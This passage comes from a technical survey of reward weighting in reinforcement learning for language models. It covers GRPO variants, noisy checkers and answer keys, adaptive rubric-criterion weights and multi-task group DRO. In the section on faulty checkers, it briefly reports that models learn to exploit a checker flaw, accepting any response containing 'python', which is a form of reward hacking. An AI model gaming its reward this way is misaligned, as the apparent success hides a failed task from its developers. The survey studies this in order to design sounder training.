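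Heckel and colleagues tested the $\gamma = 1$ weight on TinyZero. They derived it from a method that samples prompts in proportion to $1-\hat p$, which has the same effect on average as F-GRPO's factor. It did worse than Linear-R, Sqrt-R and Plateau-R. For a weak base model, only reducing the weight of easy prompts seems less effective than also raising the weight of hard ones and learning from complete failures. The experiment measured only pass@1, so it doesn't show which design best preserves pass@256.

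### Faulty checkers

All three designs infer difficulty from the checker's verdicts and assume that these are right. Suppose the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability $a$ and rejects a correct one with probability $b$. The measured success rate is then, on average,

$$a + (1-a-b)\,p.$$

Wrongly accepted answers matter most on hard prompts, where correct answers are rare. If $a = 0.02$ and $b = 0$, about 2% of accepted answers are wrong for a prompt with $p = 0.5$, but two thirds are wrong at $p = 0.01$. On an unsolvable prompt, every accepted answer is wrong, and 15% of groups of eight contain at least one. If a group contains exactly one, its advantage is +7 under Linear-R, 2.65 under GRPO and 2.3 under F-GRPO with $\gamma = 1$. Chakma and colleagues note that even with a perfect checker, the gradient for a hard prompt is imprecise because it depends on few correct rollouts. Linear-R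 amplifies that imprecision as well.

A wrong answer key can make an easy prompt look impossible. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes wrong keys by whether the model can produce the wrong answer itself. If it can't, every rollout fails. GRPO, F-GRPO and DARO then ignore the prompt, while Linear-R trains the model away from answers that may all be correct. If the model occasionally produces the wrong answer, the prompt looks hard but learnable, and all the methods reward the mistake.

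Lowering the weight of easy prompts offers some protection when the checker occasionally rejects a correct answer. If all eight of the model's answers to a prompt are correct but the checker rejects one, GRPO trains against the rejected answer with an effective weight of 0.33. F-GRPO reduces this to 0.12 or 0.04, depending on $\gamma$.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies and found that rule-based checkers for mathematics rarely accept wrong answers but reject 7% to 14% of correct ones on average, often because of formatting. These wrong rejections tend to cluster within a group, so more groups appear to fail completely. The rate of wrong rejections can also depend on difficulty. One checker that worked without an answer key rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. With such a checker,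 a low measured success rate partly reflects the checker's mistakes.

The damage depends on the kind of error. Random errors multiply the useful part of the gradient by $1-a-b$, ignoring GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the model mostly learns more slowly. Wrong acceptances are worse than this formula implies. In one code-generation experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, with a factor of 0.3, pass@1 was 16.0% when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6% when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8% for a perfect checker.

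Errors that the model can learn to exploit do far more harm. In a controlled arithmetic task, a checker that accepted any response containing the word "python" reduced pass@1 from 85.6% to 0.6%. Linear-R may be especially vulnerable to this because it gives a large advantage to the first response that triggers the flaw.

Estimates of how many wrong answer keys a model can tolerate in training vary. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some of the keys with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Replacing up to 30% of the keys made little difference in most settings. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% replaced, while Llama's results deteriorated once 50% were replaced. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that earlier work overstated this tolerance, because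 at least 16% of the supposedly wrong keys in a widely used dataset were correct. With those removed, training on only wrong keys gave accuracy 8% to 10% lower than training on clean data, and training with 10% wrong keys gave accuracy 1.5% lower.

Zhu and Kang also tested whether a different algorithm could compensate for wrong answer keys. With half the keys wrong, Dr. GRPO and DAPO did about as well as plain GRPO, and on MATH-500 all three scored more than 3% below GRPO trained on clean data. Correcting the keys worked better. Zhu and Kang found errors in 372 of the reference answers in a sample of 600 questions that asked for database queries. Five models trained on the original sample were 5% to 12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected one.

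## Weighting the criteria and objectives inside one reward

When a judge scores rollouts on several criteria, difficulty weights can act inside the reward itself, which is usually a fixed weighted sum,

$$R_i = \sum_k w_k\, s_{ik},$$

where $s_{ik}$ is the score of rollout $i$ on criterion $k$ and the weights $w_k$ stay the same throughout training.

### Why a fixed sum keeps rewarding fluency

With equal weights, raising fluency from 9 to 9.5 out of 10 earns as much reward as raising compliance with a difficult instruction from 2 to 2.5. This would not matter if all rollouts were equally fluent, since GRPO subtracts the group's average, which cancels any score that every rollout shares. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) found that 52% to 81% of their yes-or-no rubric criteria got the same verdict for every rollout in a group.

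Even with fixed weights, a criterion has less influence once most rollouts satisfy it, but the reduction is not always enough. As with a single 0/1 reward, if a share $p_k$ of the group satisfies the criterion, its effective weight is $w_k\,p_k(1-p_k)$ before GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total reward. This weight is about a fifth as large at $p_k = 0.95$ as at $p_k = 0.5$.

*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four rollouts and two rewards. The model has nearly mastered the first reward, so the rollouts' scores on it differ from the group's average only by random amounts of up to 0.03. The model is just starting to learn the second reward, on which the first rollout scores 0.04 and the others score zero. The first rollout is therefore 0.03 above the group's average on the second reward, but a randomly low score on the first reward cancels this difference,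 and its advantage is zero. The second rollout gets the highest advantage, +1.63, only because its score on the first reward was randomly high.

Dividing by the standard deviation can make this worse. Suppose that no rollout in a group meets the difficult criterion, and half score 9.4 for fluency and half 9.6. The advantages are then −1 and +1, the same as if the scores were 2 and 10. GDPO, a GRPO variant, normalises each reward separately before adding them, and has a similar weakness. In a second example from He and colleagues, GDPO inflates random differences of 0.05 in a mastered reward to 1.41, while the real signal in the other reward becomes 1.73.

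### How Focal Reward sets its weights

Huang and colleagues designed Focal Reward for this problem. The method adds no judging, because it uses the same criterion scores twice.

1. The algorithm scores the rollouts with the base weights. Each rollout's reward $R_i$ is its tally of wins and losses against the others in the group.
2. It converts the tallies into shares that add up to 1 and are larger for stronger rollouts, $r_i = e^{R_i/T} / \sum_j e^{R_j/T}$.
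3. It estimates each criterion's saturation as the average score on that criterion, weighted by these shares and divided by the maximum score: $P_k = \sum_i r_i\,\bar s_{ik} / S_{\max}$.
4. It multiplies each base weight by $(1 - P_k + \varepsilon)^\gamma$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, and rescales the weights so that their total is unchanged.
5. It computes the margins, wins and losses again with the new weights, and the resulting tallies are the rewards used in training.

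The shares in the second step keep weak rollouts from dominating the estimate. In a plain average over the whole group, a few poor rollouts could make a criterion look neglected even if the best ones already satisfy it. Huang and colleagues used eight rollouts and $T = 10$. If every comparison has a clear winner and the rollouts form a strict ranking, the tallies run from +14 to −14 in steps of 4. The top rollout then gets 34% of the weight, and the top four together get 83%.

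The following calculation uses three criteria with equal base weights and saturations of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.30, with $\gamma = 2$ and a negligible $\varepsilon$.

| Criterion | $P$ | $(1-P)^2$ | Share of the weight before | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fluency | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 33.3% | 0.4% |
| Detail | 0.70 | 0.0900 | 33.3% | 15.5% |
| First-person role play | 0.30 | 0.4900 | 33.3% | 84.1% |

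Suppose one rollout scores 10, 8 and 2 on these criteria and another scores 9, 7 and 3. The first wins under equal weights, with an average of 6.7 against 6.3, but the second wins under the new weights, 3.6 to 3.0. The new weights are so uneven that a gain of 0.05 points in role play would offset the loss of all ten points for fluency.

The weights were less extreme in actual training. When Huang and colleagues sorted criteria into fifths by headroom, the fifth with the most headroom received 38% of the total weight. The fifth with the least received 6%, down from about 30% under fixed weights proposed by GPT-4o. Reweighting also reversed few outcomes. About 70% stayed the same, and another 20% changed from a narrow win or loss to a clear one in the same direction.

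Huang and colleagues' theory supports the method less than it seems to, because their proof is largely circular. They assume that the useful signal in each criterion is proportional to the base weight times a power of the headroom, and conclude that the best weights are proportional to the same product. They also prove that adding a constant to every score on one criterion changes that criterion's saturation but none of the comparisons, so the method depends on how strict the judge is. If the judge never gives more than 8 out of 10 for tone, tone keeps at least 16 times the weight of an equally important criterion with a saturation of 0.95, even when the model can't raise its tone score any further.

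### Results with Focal Reward

Huang and colleagues trained three Qwen models on prompts with rubrics, using GSPO, a variant of GRPO, and a language model as the judge. They compared four fixed ways of combining the scores with two versions of Focal Reward, one starting from uniform weights and the other from weights assigned by GPT-4o. On six benchmarks covering chat, writing, emotional intelligence, science and medicine, the GPT-4o version beat the strongest fixed method in all 18 model-benchmark comparisons, while the uniform version lost one, 59.8 to 60.2.

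| Model | Average of the best fixed method | Average of the best Focal Reward version | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.49 | 45.68 | 2.19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.64 | 60.02 | 1.38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.36 | 68.86 | 2.50 |

The consistency of the gains is better evidence than the size of any one of them, since the scores have no error bars. More than half of the gain on the largest model comes from one benchmark, Arena-Hard, where the score rose from 80.2 to 88.7. Models trained with Focal Reward wrote shorter responses than those trained with fixed weights (1,083 tokens against 1,351 for Qwen2.5-7B on general prompts), so the judges' bias towards long answers does not explain the gains. The shorter responses also cut the time per training step from 282 to 175 seconds.

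On Qwen2.5-7B, Focal Reward averaged 48.62 across the four general benchmarks, compared with 46.15 for uniform fixed weights. In two ablations, estimating saturation from all rollouts equally lowered the average to 46.70, and keeping the first computed weights for the rest of training lowered it to 46.04. If these differences exceed the noise between runs, nearly all of the benefit depends on measuring saturation on the stronger rollouts and updating it as the model changes.

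Min-Score, one of the fixed methods, uses a response's lowest criterion score as its reward, much as max-min weighting focuses on the weakest task. It averaged 2.9 to 5.1 points below the best fixed weighted sum, plausibly because it ignores differences between responses on all but their worst criterion and so discards much of the judge's feedback.

To find out which criteria improved, Huang and colleagues classed a criterion as hard if the untrained model's average score on it was below 5 out of 10, and as easy if the average was above 8.5. The table shows the share of rollouts that passed a score threshold.

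| Training data and model | Hard criteria (%), fixed → Focal | Easy criteria (%), fixed → Focal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.2 → 47.4 | 88.6 → 88.2 |
| General, Qwen3-8B | 35.9 → 42.6 | 87.9 → 87.6 |
| General, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 29.4 → 34.5 | 88.1 → 87.8 |
| Science, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.0 → 49.4 | 89.3 → 90.1 |
| Science, Qwen3-8B | 41.6 → 49.2 | 88.4 → 89.0 |
| Science, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 38.4 → 47.5 | 88.7 → 89.2 |

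Over 500 training steps, pass rates on hard criteria rose by 5 to 10 points, while those on easy criteria changed by less than one point, falling in the general domain and rising in science. The model therefore met easy criteria about as often as before on average, but pass rates on a few of them could still have fallen sharply. The figures also don't measure qualities that the rubrics left out.

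Focal Reward gives easy criteria some protection, because a criterion regains weight when its score falls, but only after a large drop. In the example with three criteria, fluency would have to fall from 0.95 to about 0.75 before it regained even 10% of the weight. A stronger protection is probably that easy criteria seldom conflict with hard ones. For example, a model can stay in first person without becoming less fluent.

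### Contrast between rollouts as the signal

A low score shows that there is room to improve but not that the model can currently learn to. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, point out that many important criteria are either saturated or out of reach for the current model. Their method, POW3R, therefore gives more weight to the criteria on which the rollouts differ. For yes-or-no verdicts, Yazdani and colleagues write its contrast measure and the resulting multiplier as

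$$g_k = \sqrt{p_k(1-p_k) + \varepsilon}, \qquad \alpha_k = \text{clip}\!\left(1 - \lambda + \lambda\,\frac{g_k}{\bar g},\; \alpha_{\min},\; \alpha_{\max}\right),$$

where $\bar g$ is the average contrast in the criterion's category and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how far the multiplier can depart from 1. The multipliers move gradually towards these values, with one update per pass through the data, and multiply the human-assigned weights.

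Tyagi and colleagues tested POW3R with three starting models on two datasets, one text-only and one that also included images. POW3R did better than GRPO with fixed rubric weights in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same plateau in 2.5 to 4 times fewer training steps. The measures included strict completion, the share of prompts whose response satisfies every required criterion. Yazdani and colleagues found a smaller benefit in an independent comparison on four rubric datasets, with GPT-5.5 as the judge and one run per method. Qwen3.5-4B satisfied 74.3% of criteria after training with POW3R and 73.4% with fixed weights. Their own method did best, at 75.1%. It replaces the weighted sum with a statistical model from educational testing, which infers a response's overall quality from which criteria it passes and fails.

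SAW also measures how much rewards vary, but relative to their average. For each reward it computes the coefficient of variation over the whole batch and makes the weights proportional to it:

$$\text{CV}_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}, \qquad \omega_k = \frac{\text{CV}_k}{\sum_l \text{CV}_l}.$$

He and colleagues tested SAW on tool calling, with automatic checks of each call's format and correctness. Correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while format took much longer, so SAW shifted weight to format. Accuracy on the BFCL-v4 benchmark rose slightly in all four comparisons.

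| Model | GRPO, fixed → SAW (%) | GDPO, fixed → SAW (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 32.55 → 33.53 | 33.82 → 34.02 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36.27 → 36.35 | 35.58 → 36.62 |

He and colleagues describe the coefficient of variation as a measure of how informative a reward is. But for a 0/1 reward it equals $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which grows as the success rate $p$ falls, until no rollout succeeds. SAW therefore gives more weight to whatever scores lowest, as Focal Reward does, whereas POW3R gives more weight to whatever splits the group most evenly. The table gives each method's multiplier for a yes-or-no criterion relative to its value at $p = 0.5$, without caps or smoothing, and with $\lambda = 1$ for POW3R.

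| Method | Multiplier | $p=0.95$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.05$ | $p=0$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Focal Reward, $\gamma=2$ | $(1-p)^2$ | 0.01 | 1 | 3.6 | 4 |
| SAW | $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ | 0.23 | 1 | 4.4 | 0 |
| POW3R | $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 0.44 | 1 | 0.44 | 0 |

These multipliers multiply the factor $p(1-p)$ that a weighted sum already applies. The product peaks at $p = 1/2$ for POW3R and at $p = 1/4$ for both SAW and the focal factor. So even the methods that favour low scores train hardest on criteria that about a quarter of rollouts meet, and none of these methods gets a gradient from a criterion that every rollout fails.

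The coefficient of variation also depends on where a reward's scale begins. In the tool-calling experiment, the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, and SAW adds 3 to make the average positive. If most responses score between 0 and 3, the shifted average is at least 3 and the coefficient is small, even if the model still has much to learn. If the same scores were measured from 0, the coefficient would be larger and correctness would keep more weight.

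### Weights from gradients and trade-offs

The methods so far use only scores. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, propose two other methods for training on several objectives at once. In their main experiments, they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with three rule-based 0/1 rewards, for accuracy, conciseness and clarity.

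Both proposals refer to the Pareto front, the set of results in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Lu and colleagues argue that a fixed weighted sum can miss parts of this front. For example, if three models score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two objectives, no fixed weights select the balanced third model, because one of the others always has a weighted score of at least 0.5. Changing the weights during training may not remove this limitation, because if the weights settle, the model again maximises a fixed sum.

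The first method, hypervolume-guided adaptation, leaves the human-specified weights alone. The hypervolume is the volume of all score combinations that at least one checkpoint so far matches or exceeds. After each step the algorithm evaluates the model on validation problems, computes the increase in hypervolume $\Delta\text{HV}$, and multiplies every reward in the next step by

$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta\text{HV}).$$

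The multiplier is 0.5 if the new checkpoint adds no improvement and approaches 2 as the improvement grows. It scales up all objectives together after a step that made progress, so it favours neither the lowest-scoring objective nor the most learnable one. Average accuracy, length and clarity all improved in four of the nine combinations of algorithm and base weights that Lu and colleagues tried.

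The method should have little effect with GRPO, because the multiplier is the same for every rollout in a step and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it, except where a KL penalty is part of the reward. Yet accuracy with GRPO rose from 83.2% to 85.0% under one set of base weights and fell from 83.2% to 82.5% under another, so differences of a point or two in these experiments are probably noise.

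The second method does change the weights. For each objective it computes the gradient $\nabla J_i$ and an influence score, and then updates the weight:

$$I_i = \Big\langle \nabla J_i,\; \sum_k \nabla J_k \Big\rangle, \qquad w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\, e^{\eta I_i/\mu}}{\sum_k w_k\, e^{\eta I_k/\mu}}.$$

Here $\eta$ is a learning rate and $\mu$ limits how fast the weights move. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large and points in the same direction as the others, so the method favours objectives that the model can learn now and that help with the others. In the mathematics runs, the model learned conciseness quickly, and the weight on it fell from 1/3 to about 0.2. Most of the lost weight moved to accuracy. He et al. object that such methods need extra backward passes, which take a lot of compute for a language model. Lu et al. reduced the compute by calculating these gradients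 only for the middle layers.

With GRPO, the gradient-based weights gave 83.6% accuracy with 650 tokens per response and a clarity of 0.98. The best fixed weights in the same comparison matched the accuracy but needed 831 tokens, with a clarity of 0.95. However, the hypervolume experiments included fixed-weight runs with a different learning-rate schedule, and the one that emphasised conciseness and clarity practically matched the gradient-based weights, with 83.7% accuracy, 650 tokens and a clarity of 0.97. The choice of schedule seems to matter about as much as the choice between fixed and adaptive weights, though the settings differed in other ways too, so this result does not show that the gradient-based method is useless.

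### Unmeetable criteria and unreliable judges

Some criteria are impossible to satisfy, such as citing a source that does not exist. Focal Reward does not distinguish these from difficult criteria. Suppose two ordinary criteria have a saturation of 0.70 and a third is impossible, with a saturation of 0.10 because the judge gives a point for trying. The third gets 82% of the weight. When the first two reach 0.95, the third gets 99.4% and keeps that share for the rest of training.

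The harm depends on whether the judge's scores vary. If every rollout gets the same single point on the impossible criterion, that criterion adds nothing to any margin, and the other two still determine the ranking. Their margins shrink, so fewer wins count as clear, but GRPO's normalisation largely makes up for that.

A criterion that the judge scores at random is much worse. Suppose its scores average about 5 out of 10, so that $P$ is 0.5, while two properly judged criteria have reached 0.9. Setting $\gamma = 2$ raises the random criterion's share of the weight from a third, under equal weights, to 93%. If the scores on all three criteria are independent and vary by the same amount, the correlation between the weighted total and the sum of the two meaningful scores drops from 0.82 to 0.06. The model then trains mostly on noise, and because it cannot raise a random score, the weight stays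 on that criterion.

Contrast-based methods such as POW3R reduce the weight of a criterion that all rollouts fail, but they can give too much weight to a criterion with random verdicts, because such verdicts split a group about as evenly as possible and so look highly informative. Yazdani and colleagues tested this by corrupting the verdicts on 30% of the criteria and comparing the resulting advantages with those from clean verdicts. On medical rubrics at a corruption level of 0.2, the cosine similarity (100% means the same direction) was 47.7% with fixed weights, 44.1% with POW3R and 38.8% with DIVA, which weights criteria by their variance alone. The order was the same on the other three datasets.

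SAW is vulnerable to rare mistakes by the judge. If no response can meet a criterion but the judge wrongly passes 2% of responses, the criterion's coefficient of variation is 7, compared with 1 for a criterion that half of the responses meet. Noise also affects Lu and colleagues' second method, because it lengthens an objective's gradient and the influence score includes the square of that length.

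Good judges make few random errors. When Yazdani and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for three verdicts on the same criterion and response, individual verdicts differed from the majority only 1.3% of the time. For less consistent judges, *RAR^2* (2026) proposes collecting repeated verdicts, using them to estimate each criterion's reliability, and dropping unreliable criteria. This method outperformed strong baselines on three benchmarks and agreed more closely with expert assessments.

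Repetition does not help when the judge makes the same mistake every time. In an example from *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026), a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent operation. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The response only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as satisfied. To measure how common such errors are, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had received credit for a criterion and deleted the content that earned it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 70%.

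When the judge gives false credit for a requirement, headroom-based weighting treats the requirement as saturated and reduces its weight, even though the model is not meeting it. An unmeetable criterion has the opposite effect. To address false credit, Fan and Yoon ask the judge to score whether the response satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required content and whether the evidence supports it, and then use the lowest of the three scores. A tighter criterion also helps, because reweighting cannot correct the judge's misreading of a requirement.

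Another option is to change the rubric itself. *RARE* (2026) replaces saturated criteria, which no longer separate the current responses, with new ones aimed at the differences that remain, then has the judge score the same responses again. But a replaced criterion disappears from that rubric, so it cannot regain weight if the model gets worse at it.

### Floors, caps and the designer's priorities

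A simple safeguard is to guarantee each criterion a minimum share. The constant $\varepsilon$ in Focal Reward partly does this. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the shares in the three-criterion example change from 0.4%, 15% and 84% to 2.7%, 19.5% and 77.8%. *CompoWorld* (2026), which trains agents on tasks with checklists, uses a gentler formula with weights proportional to $\lambda + (1 - p_k)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the same three criteria would get 22%, 31% and 47%, and no criterion could have more than three times the weight of another.

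POW3R limits the multiplier directly. If its bounds were 0.5 and 2, the ratio between two criteria's weights could change by at most a factor of four. It also averages over categories, so weight can move between two accuracy criteria, for example, but not from accuracy to style. Lu and colleagues prove that the ratio between two of their weights stays bounded if the learning rate shrinks fast enough, which mainly guarantees numerical stability. With three objectives, gradients of length at most 1 and step sizes that add up to 1, the bound still allows one weight to grow to 403 times another when the two start equal.

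Floors and caps also limit the damage from the bad criteria described above, but they make the weights respond more slowly to good ones. In the random-judge example, a 50% cap on any one criterion would have left the two meaningful criteria with half the weight instead of 7%.

Neither device ensures that important criteria keep their larger weights. If a designer gives safety five times the weight of style, and their saturations are 0.95 and 0.60, the focal factor with $\gamma = 2$ changes the ratio of their weights from 5:1 to roughly 1:13. Huang and colleagues found that uniform weights and GPT-4o's weights became very similar after reweighting, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and they present this as robustness to the choice of starting weights. It also means that reweighting removed most of the priorities set by the starting weights.

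He and colleagues let the designer multiply SAW's weights by fixed priorities. The priorities then survive as factors, but a large enough difference in the coefficients of variation can still outweigh them. Fan and Yoon go further and fix the order. Each criterion belongs to one of four classes, from nice-to-have through should-have and must-have to contraindication, with base weights $\omega_1 < \omega_2 < \omega_3 < \omega_4$. Criteria with the same role form a group $g$, and a criterion of class $h$ in that group has the weight

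$$w_k = \omega_h\, e^{\tau_g}, \qquad \tau_g \leftarrow \tau_g + \eta\,(L_g - \bar L),$$

where $L_g$ is the rate at which the model fails the group's criteria and $\bar L$ is the average over groups. The failure rates come from a separate grading pass, not from the training reward.

A cap keeps each multiplier within the smallest ratio between neighbouring classes. If the base weights were 1, 2, 4 and 8, every multiplier would lie between 0.5 and 2. The cap alone would let the weight of a nice-to-have criterion rise from 1 to 2 while that of a should-have fell from 2 to 1, so a second rule keeps the classes in order among criteria with comparable roles. MetaRubric raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, by 6 to 20 points over GRPO with a fixed judge. The method also changes how the judge gives credit and how the criteria are worded, so the result does not isolate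 the effect of the weights.

Tyagi and colleagues argue that training can temporarily depart from the designer's weights because those weights reflect what should matter in the final answer, not what the current model can learn from. They keep the human weights for evaluation and adapt only the training reward. This argument is convincing as long as the criteria are compatible. For example, a model that is already safe loses little if training focuses on style for a while.

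When criteria conflict, their weights determine how much loss on one a gain on another can offset. If safety and style are weighted 1 to 13, a one-point gain in style offsets a loss of up to 13 points in safety, which no designer who chose 5 to 1 would accept. How often this happens depends on how the criteria's scores covary across rollouts. Lu and colleagues found a conflict with Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, where shortening the responses consistently lowered accuracy and adaptive weights brought only limited gains. Giving some criteria strict priority avoids bad trade-offs but can lower overall performance. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, a fixed method that enforced certain requirements as hard rules gating the rest of the reward averaged 3 to 5 points below the best weighted sum.

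## Weighting whole tasks, and what becomes of rare ones

When developers train one model on several tasks at once, they usually maximise the average reward, so large gains on one task can hide failure on another. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) aims for the best worst case instead. In its group version, the training data consist of $K$ groups, which can be tasks, and the learner solves

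$$\max_\theta\;\min_{z}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k\,J_k(\theta), \qquad z_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_k z_k = 1,$$

where $J_k(\theta)$ is the model's average reward on group $k$ and $z_k$ is the group's weight. For any given model, the sum is lowest when all the weight is on the group with the lowest reward, so this max-min goal amounts to raising the lowest reward. In practice, the algorithm alternates between raising the weight of groups that do badly and updating the model with the new weights.

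All-or-nothing weights tend to make training unstable, so many versions soften them. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding a bonus for evenly spread weights makes each group's weight proportional to $e^{\eta L_k}$, where $L_k$ is the group's loss. With losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and $\eta = 2$, the weights are 16%, 30% and 54%. A larger $\eta$ brings the weights closer to the strict worst case.

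### Task weights from rewards

Group DRO normally uses the loss to tell which group does worst. *Multi-Task GRPO* points out that this fails with GRPO, whose loss is zero both when every rollout is wrong and when every rollout is correct. A task the model cannot do at all therefore has the same loss as one it has mastered. Multi-Task GRPO instead computes the weights from the tasks' rewards and uses the GRPO loss only to train the model.

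The algorithm keeps an adjustable number $\xi_k$ for each task and converts these numbers to weights with a softmax, $z_k = e^{\xi_k}/\sum_j e^{\xi_j}$. In its strict worst-task form, the update is

$$\xi_k \leftarrow \xi_k - \beta\, z_k\Big(J_k - \sum_j z_j J_j\Big).$$

A task gains weight if its reward is below the current weighted average. For example, if three tasks start with equal weights and have rewards of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the average is 0.5, so the third task gains weight.

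| Task's reward | Distance from the average (0.5) | Change in $\xi$ with $\beta = 1$ | New weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | +0.3 | −0.1 | 30.1% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 33.2% |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | +0.1 | 36.7% |

With the new weights, the weighted average is only 0.48, so the middle task starts to lose weight as well. If the rewards stayed the same, the weakest task would end up with nearly all the weight. In the experiments, the AdamW optimiser applied this gradient with a learning rate of 0.025, so the first step would have changed the weights by less than one percentage point.

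The researchers observed this collapse in their three-task mixture of Countdown (reaching a target number by arithmetic), Zebra (logic puzzles) and ARC (inferring a transformation from examples). The weight repeatedly jumped to whichever task was currently worst, and after the early steps Countdown received almost none. Both worst-task and average accuracy were low. A neglected task is also slow to recover, because its gradient is proportional to its weight. A task 0.3 below the average has a gradient of 0.1 if its weight is a third, but only 0.003 if its weight is 1%. AdamW compensates for some of this difference.

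To prevent the collapse, Multi-Task GRPO replaces $J_k$ in the update with

$$s_k = I_k + \lambda J_k,$$

where $I_k$ is the change in the task's GRPO objective over the latest step. The change is informative even though the level is not, because it shows whether the step made the better rollouts more likely. Suppose that in the example above only the weakest task is improving, with $I = 0.10$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the signals are 0.16, 0.10 and 0.14, so the stalled middle task gains the most weight and the weakest task loses a little. With $\lambda = 1.2$, they are 0.96, 0.60 and 0.34, and the weakest task gains the most.

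The researchers also tried a simpler remedy, pulling the numbers $\xi_k$ back towards zero. A strong pull prevented the collapse and did about as well on the worst of three tasks, but on a mixture of nine tasks its worst-task accuracy was lower than DAPO's.

The improvement signal does not keep an impossible task from gaining too much weight. Such a task has the lowest reward and never improves, so both terms keep raising its weight. This is the same problem as the unmeetable criterion, but for a whole task. The method assumes that the developer has left no impossible tasks in the mixture.

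### Uneven rates of silent groups

A task's weight has little effect if most of its groups provide no learning signal. Suppose two tasks each supply half of the prompts, but 75% of the first task's groups and 20% of the second's provide no signal. After those groups are filtered out, the first task makes up only 24% of the batch. DAPO's dynamic sampling fills the batch with more prompts but does not correct this imbalance.

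Multi-Task GRPO's sampler does so in four steps.

1. It draws a target number of usable prompts for each task according to the weights $z_k$.
2. It multiplies each task's share of the generated prompts by $1/(1-\rho_k)$, where $\rho_k$ is the task's recent rate of silent groups. The factor is at most 5.
3. It generates rollouts for three times as many prompts as the batch needs and removes the silent groups.
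4. If a task is still short of its target, it samples more prompts from that task, for up to ten rounds in the three-task experiment and two in the nine-task one.

In the example, the factors are 4 and 1.25, so the first task supplies 76% of the generated prompts and half of the usable ones. In the three-task experiment, the extra generation made each step about 10% slower than DAPO's. Multi-Task GRPO still reached 50% worst-task accuracy in 39 hours, while DAPO took 98.

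An ablation on the three tasks kept the adaptive weights but removed the sampler. ARC received a weight of about 0.80 but made up only about 0.45 of the filtered batch. Worst-task accuracy rose from GRPO's 30.3% to 41.9%, while average accuracy fell from 52.0% to 43.9%. If the worst-task and average figures come from the same checkpoint, no task scored above 48%, whereas GRPO's best task scored at least 62%. The weights would then have made the tasks more equal partly by lowering accuracy on the best one.

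The sampler alone, with equal task weights, reached 54.6% on the worst task and 68.9% on average, compared with 52.6% and 65.2% for DAPO. Adding adaptive weights raised the worst-task score by about 4 points, to 58.8%. Most of the improvement over GRPO therefore came from replacing silent groups and keeping the tasks in proportion.

### Results on three mixtures

All three experiments used automatically checked answers. In the first two, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer in the right format 0.1, and anything else 0. The baselines included SEC, a self-evolving curriculum that favours tasks with large advantages.

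| Model and mixture | GRPO, worst task (%) | DAPO, worst task (%) | Multi-Task GRPO, worst task (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, three tasks of medium difficulty | 30.3 | 52.6 | 58.8 ($\lambda = 0.25$) |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, easy, medium and hard versions of the three tasks | about 30 | about 40 | 46.3 ($\lambda = 1.2$) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics, ARC, chemistry and physics | 15.0 | 25.0 | 37.6 ($\lambda = 0.2$) |

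The gains over GRPO are large. The 6-point gains over DAPO in the first two rows are less certain because each task had only 200 test problems, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points if each problem counts once. The third row shows a larger gain over DAPO on a more varied mixture. *Multi-Task GRPO* also reports a run with another model, OLMo-3 7B, on four sciences, in which the baselines' worst-task accuracy peaked and then declined, while Multi-Task GRPO's did not.

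In the nine-task experiment, raising $\lambda$ improved results on the worst task, the hard version of Zebra, but lowered average accuracy. At $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.3, the method favoured tasks that were improving slowly, which were mostly hard ones. The model then did better on the hard tasks than a model trained with DAPO, and worse on the easy ones. Because this comparison is with DAPO, it doesn't show that the model became worse at the easy tasks than it was before training.

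### Grouping prompts by difficulty

Group DRO can also work without task labels. Panaganti and colleagues sort prompts into ten bins by how often at least one of eight rollouts has recently been correct, then multiply the advantages in each bin by a weight that grows exponentially with the bin's average loss. They use the average because a total would favour bins with more prompts. For example, ninety prompts with a loss of 0.2 each have a total loss of 18, which is more than the 8 from ten prompts with a loss of 0.8 each.

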